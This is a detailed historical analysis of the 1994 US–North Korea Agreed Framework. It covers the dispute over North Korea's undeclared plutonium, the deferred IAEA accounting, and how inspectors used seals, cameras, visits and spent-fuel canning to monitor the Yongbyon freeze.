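# Freeze monitoring and deferred accounting under the 1994 US–North Korea Agreed Framework

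## North Korea's plutonium programme and the dispute of 1992–1994

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to halt its plutonium-producing plants and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspection body, check that they stayed shut. In return it would get fuel oil and, over about a decade, two modern power reactors. The two governments put off the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made. IAEA inspectors monitored the plants for eight years, until North Korea expelled them in December 2002, but were never able to start accounting for the earlier plutonium.

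The dispute over that earlier plutonium began in 1992 and nearly led to war in 1994. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how plutonium is made and what traces the process leaves.

### The reactor and the reprocessing plant

The programme centred on a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. The reactor started up in 1986 and ran on natural uranium, which North Korea mines itself, so it needed no enrichment plant. Uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and graphite blocks slow the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. Uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorbs some of these neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. According to Brookings (2016), North Korea based the design on declassified British blueprints. Britain had used such reactors in the 1950s for both bombs and electricity.

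North Korea called the plant a 5-megawatt reactor, after its electrical output. For plutonium production the heat output matters more, and that was 20 to 30 megawatts. The physicist David Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) gives a rule of thumb that each megawatt of heat sustained for a day in this type of reactor yields about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium. At 25 megawatts, running 80 per cent of the time, the reactor would produce 25 × 0.8 × 365 × 0.9 grams, or about 6.6 kilograms a year. Few people thought it had run that well, especially in its first years.

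The longer fuel stays in the reactor core, the more plutonium builds up in it, but a growing share of that plutonium is plutonium-240, which bomb designers do not want. The proportion of plutonium-240 therefore roughly indicates how long and how intensely the operators irradiated a batch of fuel.

Plutonium in spent fuel cannot be used in a weapon until operators extract it by reprocessing the fuel. They dissolve the used fuel rods, remove the radioactive fission products, then separate the plutonium from the uranium and purify it. This leaves a lot of radioactive waste containing traces of the same plutonium, so anyone who can sample the waste can check claims about the extracted plutonium.

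| Plant | Purpose | State in 1992–1994 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 MW(e) reactor, Yongbyon | Irradiates about 8,000 rods, some 50 tonnes of uranium | Operating since 1986 |
| Fuel fabrication plant, Yongbyon | Makes the rods | Built |
| Radiochemical Laboratory, Yongbyon | Reprocessing, in a six-storey building 180 metres long | One line had run; a second was nearly complete by March 1994 |
| 50 MW(e) reactor, Yongbyon | Could make 40 to 53 kg of plutonium a year | Under construction |
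| 200 MW(e) reactor, Taechon | Probably meant mainly for electricity | Under construction |
| IRT research reactor, Yongbyon | Small Soviet-supplied reactor | Under IAEA inspection since 1977 |

The unfinished plants worried Washington at least as much as the working one. Albright projected that the two Yongbyon graphite reactors alone could produce about 625 kilograms of plutonium by 2010, enough for some 125 weapons. The amount North Korea had made before 1992 was small by comparison.

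### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. The treaty requires a state without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it must declare all its nuclear material and accept inspection. Safeguards are the measurements, records and visits the IAEA uses to check that none of the material has gone into weapons. North Korea had 18 months to bring its agreement into force but took more than six years, until 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial declaration, the list of its nuclear material and facilities that is the starting point for all later checks.

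Inspectors test whether such a declaration is correct (its entries are accurate) and complete (nothing is missing). Completeness is much harder to test, because inspectors can weigh and sample what a state presents but need evidence from elsewhere to show that it left something out.

The IAEA judges whether an omission matters against the significant quantity, roughly one bomb's worth, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium. The amount actually needed depends on the bomb's design, and the US Department of Energy has disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough, as Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted. A manufacturer must also start with more metal than ends up in the device, perhaps twice as much, because some is lost at each step, though most of that can be recovered.

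North Korea declared far less than any of these amounts. Its officials said they had reprocessed once, in 1990, using a few damaged rods from the 5 MW(e) reactor, and that the rest of the original fuel was still in the core. They told Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, that they had produced about 100 grams of plutonium. Albright gives a more detailed breakdown, in which the rods had held about 130 grams and the plant recovered 90, losing 40 to waste and equipment. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001), a study from Livermore and Stanford, puts the number of rods at 86 and the declared plutonium at a 62-gram piece of metal. The 62 grams is most likely the piece that inspectors saw, and the 90 grams the whole amount recovered. The difference does not matter to the dispute, since either figure is around a hundredth of a significant quantity.

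### What the inspectors found

In July 1992 IAEA inspectors at the Radiochemical Laboratory wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. The IAEA had only recently adopted this technique, after failing to spot Iraq's weapons programme, and North Korea agreed to it voluntarily. IAEA veterans interviewed for PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* thought the North Koreans had no idea how much inspectors could learn from a smear of dust.

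The dust could be dated by its americium content. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 13 or 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has already built up. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium one year after reprocessing, 10 per cent after two years and nearly 15 per cent after three. Dust from a single campaign in 1990 should all have had the same age, but the IAEA's results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

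The plutonium in the waste tanks and the plutonium metal also differed in isotopic composition, although both supposedly came from the same rods. The waste averaged about 2.25 per cent plutonium-240 and the metal about 2.44 per cent. Blix likened them to two gloves that do not fit. The IAEA also calculated a higher irradiation level than North Korea had declared, which again implied more plutonium.

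North Korean officials said that waste from a 1975 laboratory experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation across the core. May and colleagues did not regard the mismatch between waste and metal as conclusive, since the declared campaign had run in three batches that might have differed. Solvents used to clean the glove boxes could in principle have upset the dating, but the IAEA found the same pattern in samples from nearby spots where nobody had used solvents. Individual dust particles also fell into three distinct groups by plutonium-240 content, while the metal was uniform. The uneven-core explanation needed operating records to support it, and North Korea supplied few.

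On this evidence, North Korea very likely did more reprocessing than it admitted, but the samples could not show how much more. The extra plutonium might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from the small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the 5 MW(e) reactor. The IAEA described the amount as "grams or kilograms".

### Estimates of the missing plutonium

Estimates of how much plutonium North Korea could have separated start from a 1989 shutdown of the 5 MW(e) reactor. US intelligence had observed that the shutdown lasted about 70 days, long enough to remove a good deal of fuel. From the plutonium-240 share in the IAEA's samples, Albright inferred that each tonne of discharged fuel held 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. One refuelling machine like those at the British reactors could have removed about half the core in that time, or some 25 tonnes of fuel containing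 7 kilograms of plutonium. Two machines could have removed the whole core, 50 tonnes containing 14 kilograms. After subtracting a tenth for reprocessing losses, he estimated that North Korea could have separated 6 to 13 kilograms.

Any estimate of how much plutonium North Korea could have removed from the reactor in 1989 depends heavily on how many refuelling machines it owned that year and how well the reactor had run before then. An American official told Albright that the average irradiation was lower than the samples suggested, so the whole core would have held only about 10 kilograms of plutonium.

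The US government's best-known figure comes from a November 1993 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the country's intelligence agencies. According to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea*, the agencies were sharply divided, and the estimate gave a "better than even" chance that North Korea had extracted 12 to 13 kilograms of plutonium and made one or two devices. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Later analysis at the US national laboratories raised doubts about whether North Korea had obtained enough plutonium for even one bomb. *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists other agency figures.

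| Who | Plutonium separated before inspections began |
| --- | --- |
| North Korea's declaration | About 0.09 kg |
| State Department, in the NDRC tally | 6–8 kg |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, in the same tally | 8–9 kg |
| May and colleagues | Up to 8.5 kg, or perhaps as much as 10 kg |
| Albright | 6–13 kg |
| National Intelligence Estimate, November 1993 | 12–13 kg |

The agencies' figure of 12 to 13 kilograms is almost exactly what Albright's arithmetic gives for a completely emptied core, so it looks like a worst case, however they reached it. Albright suspected that the official numbers ran high because no analyst wanted to be the one who had underestimated. South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts gave much higher estimates than the agencies did. The technical estimates fall on both sides of the 8-kilogram benchmark, so the most careful work available could not settle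 whether North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb.

### The refused special inspection

Reprocessing 25 or 50 tonnes of fuel would have left a great deal of waste, and by late 1992 the IAEA had a good idea where it might be. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites at Yongbyon that were missing from North Korea's declaration. One resembled the waste stores that the Soviet Union used to provide with its research reactors, until North Korea covered it with earth and planted trees there. The other, later known as Building 500, stood near the reprocessing plant. Early photographs showed two storeys, with trenches running towards the building from the plant. Later ones showed only the upper storey, with soil banked around the lower one. Inspectors had been inside in September 1992, when their hosts told them that the building had no basement.

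North Korea refused to let the inspectors back. Its officials maintained that both sites were military and non-nuclear, and they objected to the IAEA's use of a third country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix invoked the special inspection clause of the safeguards agreement, which the IAEA had never before used against an unwilling state. The clause allows the IAEA to request access to additional locations when what the state has provided "is not adequate" for the agency to do its job, but it does not let inspectors force their way in. If the state objects, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent. The remaining step is then to report the state to the UN Security Council.

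The IAEA Board backed Blix on 25 February 1993. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, as the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records, and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but attached no penalty; China, which could have vetoed one, abstained. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

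After the suspension, North Korea claimed a status that it had defined itself, while the IAEA held that the safeguards agreement applied in full. North Korea would accept only what it called "continuity of safeguards", which in practice meant letting inspectors change the tapes and batteries in their cameras and do some work on their seals. Between February 1993 and March 1994 the cameras at the reprocessing plant stopped at times and inspectors found broken seals, so they had to take radiation measurements and samples to look for signs of recent reprocessing. They found none, but Blix had already told the Board in December 1993 that such limited checks could no longer provide meaningful assurance even about the declared plants.

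### The fuel discharge and the crisis of June 1994

The fuel still in the reactor was one other record of its past operation. Nearly all of it had been there since 1986 if North Korea was telling the truth, but only since 1989 if North Korea had secretly replaced the core that year. Measurements on a few hundred rods could have shown which was the case, provided that inspectors knew where in the core each rod had sat, because fuel at the centre receives several times the irradiation of fuel near the edge. In February 1993 the IAEA had explained what it would need to do when the fuel was unloaded.

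In April 1994 North Korea announced that it would refuel its reactor, and on 12 May it told the IAEA that it had already begun. An IAEA team went to Pyongyang but made no progress. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample rods after they had gone into the storage pond, but by then nobody could have told which part of the core a rod had come from. Its operators had earlier said that unloading the fuel would take two months, but they used a fast new machine, worked around the clock, and had removed almost half of it by 27 May. On 2 June Blix told the Security Council that the chance to select the rods had gone. The Independent quoted him as saying "there is no way to put Humpty Dumpty together again", and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) called the situation "irreversible".

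More urgently, the discharged fuel now in the pond held about 25 kilograms of plutonium by Albright's estimate, give or take 8, enough for four or five bombs. North Korea had a reprocessing plant that might process all the fuel in as little as three and a half months.

The United States broke off talks on 3 June and began to seek sanctions. The IAEA Board suspended non-medical aid to North Korea on 10 June, and three days later North Korea quit the agency. The North had warned that sanctions would mean war. According to May and colleagues, the Pentagon estimated that a war would cause 300,000 to 500,000 military casualties in its first 90 days, but nobody gave a figure for civilians.

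Former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang in mid-June, with President Clinton's assent, and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, who was willing to halt the plutonium programme. On 22 June Clinton announced that North Korea would neither refuel the reactor nor reprocess the discharged fuel while the two governments negotiated, and that IAEA inspectors could stay to verify this. The United States would drop its push for sanctions. As Albright pointed out at the time, the pledge did not include letting the IAEA determine whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in the past. Kim died on 8 July. When the talks reopened in Geneva on 5 August, the reactor was still empty and the fuel was in its pond under IAEA seals and cameras.

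## What the Agreed Framework froze and what it postponed

The United States and North Korea outlined a bargain on 12 August 1994, a week after the Geneva talks resumed. In a statement that day, North Korea agreed to stop building its two large graphite reactors, forgo reprocessing, and replace its reactors with light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor. It had turned down an American offer of conventional power stations, according to May and colleagues, who misdate the statement to 1993. North Korea and the IAEA still disagreed about how much inspectors could examine. The Agreed Framework, which Robert Gallucci and Kang Sok Ju signed on 21 October, worked around this disagreement by letting inspectors monitor the plants immediately but making them wait years to investigate what the plants had already produced.

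### What each side promised

The official text, published by the IAEA as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), required North Korea to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" within a month and eventually dismantle them, but it did not list the facilities. The list comes from IAEA documents and a later supply agreement, and appears in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. North Korea had to stop operating the 5 MW(e) reactor, the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant, and stop building the 50 MW(e) and 200 MW(e) reactors. It also could not start building others like them.

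The IAEA and North Korea then worked out what a freeze meant in practice. North Korea could maintain the plants, or move nuclear material and equipment within them, only while inspectors watched or under some other arrangement with the IAEA. The IAEA was also to monitor components already made for the unfinished reactors, such as graphite blocks. Because maintenance continued, North Korea could restart the plants if the deal collapsed. The spent fuel was to stay in the cooling pond until the United States and North Korea found a way to dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea.

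Several smaller facilities fell outside the freeze:

- the research reactor at Yongbyon
- a fuel rod store at Yongbyon
- two small experimental assemblies, one at Yongbyon and one in Pyongyang
- about 30 places around the country that held small amounts of nuclear material

North Korea could go on using the facilities not covered by the freeze, and ordinary IAEA inspections were to resume there once the two sides had a contract for the new reactors. Until then, inspectors could do only what "continuity of safeguards" required, the same limited upkeep that North Korea had allowed in 1993.

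In return, the United States promised to arrange for light-water reactors with a total output of about 2,000 MW(e), by a "target date" of 2003. Fuel stays longer in these reactors, which makes its plutonium less suitable for bombs. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), the State Department considered this plutonium more dangerous to handle and harder to turn into a bomb with a predictable yield. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan founded a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to finance and build the reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* put the cost at $5 billion to $6 billion, which North Korea would repay without interest over the 20 years after each reactor was completed.

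Until the first light-water reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to make up for the energy it lost through the freeze. The only reactor it had been running was small and reportedly not connected to the power grid, so the oil mostly made up for electricity that unfinished reactors would have generated. Burned in a power station, 500,000 tons a year would produce roughly 200 megawatts continuously. That is close to what the three graphite reactors, rated at 255 megawatts combined, could have supplied if North Korea had finished the other two.

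The remaining promises were political. Both governments would reduce barriers to trade within three months, open liaison offices and later exchange ambassadors. The United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of its nuclear weapons. North Korea would resume dialogue with South Korea and take steps to implement their 1992 joint declaration, in which both Koreas had renounced reprocessing and uranium enrichment. The freeze did not cover enrichment, the other route to a bomb, and the two Koreas had never agreed on which sites to inspect under the declaration.

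### The order of the steps

On 15 December 1995, eight months later than the Framework had envisaged, KEDO and North Korea signed the supply agreement for the reactors. The agreement made KEDO's delivery schedule "mutually conditional" with a list of North Korean steps, as USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) reported. Together, the Framework and the supply agreement set the following order.

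| Stage | United States and KEDO | North Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one month | | Freezes the five facilities and admits IAEA monitors |
| Within three months | Begin oil deliveries; the United States eases trade restrictions | Eases trade restrictions |
| Supply agreement signed | Begin detailed planning and site work | Accepts ordinary inspections outside the freeze |
| "Significant portion" of the reactor project complete | Hold back key nuclear components | Comes into full compliance with its safeguards agreement |
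| Key nuclear components for the first reactor start to arrive | Continue deliveries | Starts sending its spent fuel abroad |
| First reactor complete | End the obligation to supply oil | Finishes sending the fuel and starts dismantling its plants |
| Second reactor complete | | Finishes dismantling |

North Korea stopped producing plutonium at the start but was to dismantle its plants only at the end. For most of the time in between, it kept the fuel and equipment it would need to resume production.

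The Agreed Framework and the supply agreement also differed in legal force. The State Department regarded the Framework as a nonbinding political agreement and pointed to the preamble, where the two governments "decided" on their actions and did not "agree" to them. GAO found the wording less clear but accepted the department's conclusion in 1996, partly because the Framework had no procedure for amendments or disputes. Department officials said Washington had wanted flexibility to respond to North Korea's behaviour. The supply agreement was binding, and the White House's *Press Briefing by Dan Poneman* (1995) stressed that it turned North Korea's nonproliferation commitments, including the freeze, into legal obligations. However, North Korea owed these obligations to KEDO, and the United States was not a party to the agreement.

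### The trigger in Article IV.3

Article IV.3 of the Framework covers the accounting for past plutonium. It required North Korea to come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement when "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before "delivery of key nuclear components". Full compliance included "taking all steps that may be deemed necessary by the IAEA" to verify that North Korea's initial declaration of 1992 was accurate and complete.

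The supply agreement defined both of the terms that fix the timing. An annex set out what counted as a significant portion, all of it before the first reactor's major systems went in. GAO and May and colleagues between them describe these elements:

- site preparation at Kumho, on North Korea's east coast
- the first reactor's containment structure, the heavy building that encloses a reactor
- its turbine building and other auxiliary buildings
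- delivery of non-nuclear equipment, including the turbine generators
- partial manufacture of the first reactor in South Korea

The parties defined "key nuclear components" using the export control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states. The list covers nuclear fuel, reactor vessels, control rods and anything that normally contains, touches or controls the primary coolant, which carries heat away from the core. It does not cover turbine generators. KEDO could therefore put up the buildings and install much of the conventional machinery without handing over anything that would make a reactor work. US officials told GAO that if North Korea then refused the accounting, it would be left with "empty shells".

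The clause does not settle whether the accounting had to start at the trigger or be finished soon afterwards. The IAEA held that North Korea would not be in full compliance until inspectors had verified its declaration and had sufficient assurance that no material was missing. On that view, the whole investigation had to fit between the trigger and the first shipment of nuclear components. The IAEA expected to need two to four years with North Korean cooperation, but KEDO's construction plan allowed only a few months. An early start would have solved this, but North Korea told the IAEA in 1996 that verification could not begin until the significant portion was complete, and GAO judged this position consistent with the Framework's time frames. A clause that set one date for starting the investigation and a later one for finishing it would have avoided the problem.

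Article IV.3 also does not mention special inspections, the procedure that had set off the crisis in 1993, or the two suspected waste sites. Senior US officials, including the secretaries of state and defense at the time, maintained that North Korea would have to accept such inspections if the IAEA considered them necessary. The wording supports this reading, since it lets the IAEA decide which steps are necessary. May and colleagues thought the agency would more likely rely on this clause than invoke its special inspection powers again.

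American firms could supply key components only under a formal nuclear cooperation agreement. A 1999 law added a condition: the president could not submit such an agreement to Congress without certifying that IAEA inspections had established the accuracy and completeness of the 1992 declaration. Any key components from the United States therefore could not ship until the accounting was finished.

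### Why the accounting came last

American officials said that they would have preferred an earlier accounting, but that North Korea would not agree to one. They told GAO that North Korea saw the delay as leverage to make the United States keep its promises. North Korea's fear that the United States might not keep them was reasonable, since it had to shut its plants within a month and wait nine years for the reactors. If the IAEA's suspicions were right, North Korea also had a simpler motive, because an accounting would have shown its declaration to be false.

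The amounts of plutonium involved made the postponement easier for the United States to accept. The White House thought the old plutonium might be enough for one or two weapons and the fuel in the pond for another five or six. The two unfinished reactors would have produced about 200 kilograms a year, which GAO equated to some 50 bombs. A former defense secretary testified that North Korea had been due to complete them in 1995 and 1996. Postponing the accounting could make the amount of old plutonium harder to establish but would not increase it, while a few more months without a freeze could have multiplied the North's stock several times over.

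Officials also argued that the United States would lose little if North Korea backed out, because in the early years North Korea would have gained some fuel oil and technical help with storing its spent fuel while its programme was frozen. They added that the freeze went further than the NPT, which allows its members to reprocess fuel and stockpile plutonium under inspection. Critics replied that North Korea had been allowed to renegotiate a treaty duty that every other member had to meet. Whether the exchange was wise is still disputed.

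Dan Poneman, a National Security Council official, told reporters in December 1995 that he was certain North Korea had not separated "one additional nanogram" of plutonium since the Framework took effect. When a reporter asked whether the country already had nuclear weapons, he answered, "We do not know what we do not know."

### The dispute over legal basis

The IAEA did not sign the Agreed Framework, but in November 1994 the UN Security Council asked it to take all the steps it deemed necessary to monitor the freeze, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved. The IAEA regarded this monitoring as work under the 1992 safeguards agreement, which it considered still fully in force. The Council had assumed the same in May 1993, when it called on North Korea to comply with that agreement. North Korea claimed that the safeguards agreement did not currently apply to the frozen facilities, and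 that it accepted monitoring there solely because of the Agreed Framework.

The disagreement determined what inspectors could ask for. A state with a safeguards agreement must report changes in its nuclear material, open its accounting records, let the IAEA make independent measurements and accept special inspections. The IAEA's lawyers had concluded, and its Board had accepted, that such agreements also entitle the agency to ask about past nuclear activities and see old operating records. On the IAEA's reading, inspectors at Yongbyon could therefore seek evidence about the past at any time, whether or not it related to the freeze.

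On its own, the Framework allowed the IAEA only to "monitor this freeze" and obliged North Korea to provide "full cooperation" for that purpose. Inspectors used seals, cameras and visits to check that the plants were idle and construction had stopped. On North Korea's reading, they could not take measurements or samples to learn about earlier production. They could confirm that the rods in the pond were spent fuel, for instance, but could not measure how much plutonium the rods contained. When the IAEA asked to put instruments on the waste tanks at the reprocessing plant, North Korea replied that the request belonged to the later accounting and that it was already cooperating fully.

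Both North Korea and the IAEA could find support in the Framework. Under Article IV.1 North Korea "will allow implementation of its safeguards agreement", with no exception for the frozen plants. But Article IV.2 restores ordinary inspections only at "the facilities not subject to the freeze", and Article IV.3 leaves full compliance for later, which would make little sense if the whole safeguards agreement already applied everywhere. The IAEA probably had the better legal case, since a nonbinding understanding between two governments can hardly suspend a treaty between one of them and a third party. But this did not help the IAEA much, because North Korea controlled access to the plants.

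North Korea's behaviour at the facilities outside the freeze suggests that the wording mattered. Article IV.2 expressly invoked the safeguards agreement for those facilities, and when inspections resumed there in March 1996, North Korea let inspectors measure nuclear material and gave them accounting reports. It still refused surface swipes, which had exposed the discrepancies in 1992 and were routine at similar plants in other countries.

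### What the text left out

The Framework sets dates for the early steps and a target date for the last one, but no date for the accounting. Its principal US negotiator told GAO that Washington had avoided promising fixed delivery dates for the reactors. Shortly after the signing, officials guessed that verification would begin in about 1999. The parties planned to set a timetable in a separate delivery protocol, to be concluded in 1997. They had not yet negotiated it in July 1998, and it is not among the eight protocols that KEDO lists, the last of which dates from 2001. May and colleagues mention an unpublished agreement that gave more detail on the reciprocal steps, so the parties may have settled more than the public documents show. Because the accounting had no fixed date, any delay in construction also delayed the accounting.

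Neither the Framework nor the agreements implementing it discussed preserving evidence during the monitoring phase, so North Korea had no express duty to do so. The State Department argued that "full cooperation" with the freeze included preserving information "by definition", and in 1996 told its delegates to the IAEA to remind the North Koreans of this. When GAO pointed out the omission, officials conceded that the duty was only "implicit". The IAEA had been warning since 1995 that the chance of ever verifying North Korea's declaration "might be lost" without an early agreement on preserving information. North Korea called the agency's requirements excessive and premature, and promised to provide the information when the time came.

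The parties also did not write down what would follow if the accounting turned up undeclared plutonium, although the IAEA's own evidence pointed to that result. May and colleagues thought the IAEA would very likely need an amended declaration to complete its work, and that the United States and North Korea would have to negotiate over whether to allow one. North Korea therefore could not know whether it would come into compliance or lose the reactors if it admitted to more plutonium. According to the official fact sheet's summary, the supply agreement's section on noncompliance dealt only with late or missing payments.

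It was also unclear what would happen to the plutonium that North Korea had already separated. The Framework provided for the removal of spent fuel from the 5 MW(e) reactor but had no equivalent provision for this plutonium. If inspectors had found several kilograms of it, the safeguards agreement would have placed it under IAEA inspection, but nothing in the Framework expressly required North Korea to send it abroad.

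## How inspectors checked that the plants stayed shut

IAEA inspectors had a simpler job under the freeze than the one North Korea had blocked in 1993, because they could check whether anyone was running or building the plants without knowing what the plants had produced in the past. Inspectors had already been at Yongbyon continuously since the refuelling crisis of May 1994. In September North Korea had let them start periodic inspections of the fuel fabrication plant and check the stock of fresh fuel rods at the reactor.

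### The first visit and the baseline

On 1 November 1994 North Korea announced that it had begun to halt its plants, according to *U.S., IAEA and North Korea move to implement nuclear deal*, a news item in Arms Control Today. An IAEA technical team checked this between 23 and 28 November by visiting all the frozen facilities at Yongbyon and the unfinished reactor at Taechon. The IAEA reported the following year that the team had found the completed plants idle and construction stopped.

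In these talks and others in January 1995, the two sides identified the critical buildings to be monitored at each site. North Korea accepted seals and cameras but refused to let inspectors measure the liquid waste at the reprocessing plant or the plutonium in the spent fuel. Blix told the IAEA Board in March that, apart from these measurements, monitoring was proceeding as the agency had envisaged. North Korea also approved ten more inspectors.

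Inspectors photographed each site at the start so that they could later tell whether anything had changed. The hardest place to photograph was the unfinished second process line at the reprocessing plant. Without pictures of it, inspectors would have struggled to prove that someone had added equipment. North Korea agreed to the photographs in January 1995, but the plant's operators objected. It agreed again in September, and by December the operators had objected again, as Blix reported in a text reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). In January 1996 the two sides reconfirmed that inspectors could continue baseline photography at all the frozen sites.

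### Seals, cameras and short-notice visits

Inspectors relied mainly on seals. An inspector attaches a seal to a door, valve or machine so that nobody can open or use it without leaving a sign of tampering. The value of an ordinary seal depends on how often someone checks it, because it does not physically stop anyone and, once broken, does not show what happened afterwards. According to GAO, inspectors frequently checked seals on equipment throughout the frozen plants.

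Video cameras covered places where people might move things without breaking a seal, including the spent fuel pond. Under the freeze, unlike in 1993, an inspector was always nearby to service them. North Korea later let the IAEA replace the old analogue cameras with digital ones, as the agency was doing worldwide.

Where North Korea would not allow seals, inspectors relied on visits at 20 minutes' to one hour's notice. Both sides regarded the visits as a stopgap until they could agree on installing equipment, mainly in parts of the reprocessing plant. North Korea could not have hidden a large reprocessing campaign within an hour, because the campaign would take weeks or months and leave radioactive solutions throughout the plant. But it could switch off a motor in that time, which became a problem with the mixer-settlers.

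Inspectors could make short-notice visits because they lived nearby. A team flying in from Vienna could never have arrived unannounced, because the agency gave North Korea two weeks' notice of each new inspector to allow time for visas. The permanent team had three or four people while the spent fuel needed attention and two by the end, and its members rotated every few weeks.

The two unfinished reactors needed much less attention. Inspectors visited a few times a year, took new photographs and compared them with the old ones. A reactor takes years to build, so North Korea had little chance to make progress unseen in the several months between visits.

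| Plant | How inspectors monitored it | What they could establish | What they could not establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 MW(e) reactor and fuel pond | Seals, cameras, frequent checks | Nobody was running the reactor or removing spent fuel | How much plutonium the fuel held |
| Fuel fabrication plant | Seals on equipment and on uranium scrap, visits | Nobody was making rods on the sealed equipment | What went on in nearby buildings closed to them |
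| Reprocessing plant | Seals, cameras, short-notice visits, later motor sensors | Nobody was reprocessing the known spent fuel | Whether the liquid waste had stayed undisturbed |
| 50 MW(e) and 200 MW(e) reactors | Photographs a few times a year | Construction had not resumed | Whether there were more reactor parts in storage elsewhere |

### Maintenance under observation

North Korea could have used maintenance as cover for bringing the plants closer to production, so the freeze allowed it only under IAEA supervision, as it did any movement of nuclear material. North Korea also had to announce maintenance in advance. By mid-1995 inspectors had watched North Korean staff carry out maintenance on the 5 MW(e) reactor.

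The rule's hardest test came in 1998, when North Korea made several requests in a row while complaining about slow progress on the light-water reactors. In May it asked the IAEA to detach some seals at the reprocessing plant so that North Korean staff could inspect and maintain the equipment. The agency agreed on condition that inspectors watched and that nobody decontaminated the equipment or put solutions through it, since either could have destroyed evidence of past reprocessing. The work began on 27 May.

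In June North Korea said that it planned to move 8,000 fresh fuel rods, enough to fill the reactor core, from a store elsewhere into the reactor building for maintenance. In August the IAEA reported that it had told North Korea the transfer was incompatible with the freeze and unnecessary for maintenance. The IAEA was right to object. The move would not have produced any plutonium, but with a full load of fuel inside the building North Korea could have restarted the reactor sooner.

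The IAEA's reports contradict two later accounts of maintenance under the freeze. Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, a paper on how to restore the freeze after its collapse, wrote that no maintenance took place at the reprocessing plant between 1994 and 2002. Alvarez (2003), a former US official who visited Yongbyon in November 1994, thought that repairing the reactor would have violated the freeze. Estimates of how fast North Korea could have restarted its plants have to allow for the upkeep that the agreement permitted.

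### Canning the spent fuel

The roughly 8,000 spent rods in the pond were the most urgent problem because they were falling apart. They were uranium metal in a thin magnesium-alloy casing, which corrodes in water. Alvarez found the pond cloudy with corrosion products and algae, its filters broken and some of the rods jumbled in their baskets. The operators had added lye to slow the corrosion, but lye can itself open pinholes in the casing. Wet uranium metal gives off hydrogen and may catch fire when lifted into the air. Another 700 or so damaged rods lay in a dry pit near the reactor.

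The corrosion also gave North Korea a reason to reprocess the fuel, since this type does not store well. Sealing the rods in cans would remove that reason and give inspectors fewer, sturdier objects to watch. The United States paid about $20 million for the work, money that Congress granted reluctantly. American contractors brought the equipment and North Korea supplied the labour.

The crew partitioned the pond to create an area of clean water, where they handled the rods with remote tools. They brushed and rinsed each rod and loaded the rods into 400 stainless steel canisters, about 20 to a canister. They fastened each lid with about 20 bolts, drained the water through a valve and filled the canister with argon containing a little oxygen, which slowed further corrosion. Each canister had a serial number, and the IAEA and the US Department of Energy recorded how many rods went into it. The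 canisters then went into underwater racks, which inspectors sealed. In 1995 the IAEA had asked for small design changes to the racks so that seals would work under water.

Canning began at the end of April 1996 and was about 60 per cent complete by March 1997 and 97 per cent complete in late April 1998, when North Korea stopped it. Officials in Pyongyang linked its completion to progress on the rest of the Agreed Framework. That June they told the IAEA that the remaining rods were still corroding and would have to be either canned or reprocessed, and they linked the maintenance at the reprocessing plant to the possibility of reprocessing. The remaining 3 per cent, about 240 of 8,000 rods, would have held less than a kilogram of plutonium, based on Albright's estimate for the whole core. That was far too little for a bomb, but reprocessing the rods would have broken the freeze. At the end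 of April 2000, the crews finished canning the rods they could retrieve.

#### What the inspectors could measure

During canning, inspectors confirmed that the rods were genuine spent fuel. They took a basic gamma radiation reading of each rod, which showed that it had been in a reactor, because used fuel is intensely radioactive and fresh fuel is not. They also weighed the rods to check that they were uranium metal, which is much denser than most materials someone might have used to make a dummy.

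North Korea refused the plutonium measurements and also did not allow detailed gamma spectra, which identify isotopes by the energy of the radiation they emit. The spectra would have helped inspectors work out how long each rod had spent in the running reactor. The IAEA had wanted to do this work during canning, while the rods were still accessible, because doing it later might mean reopening the canisters at significant extra cost.

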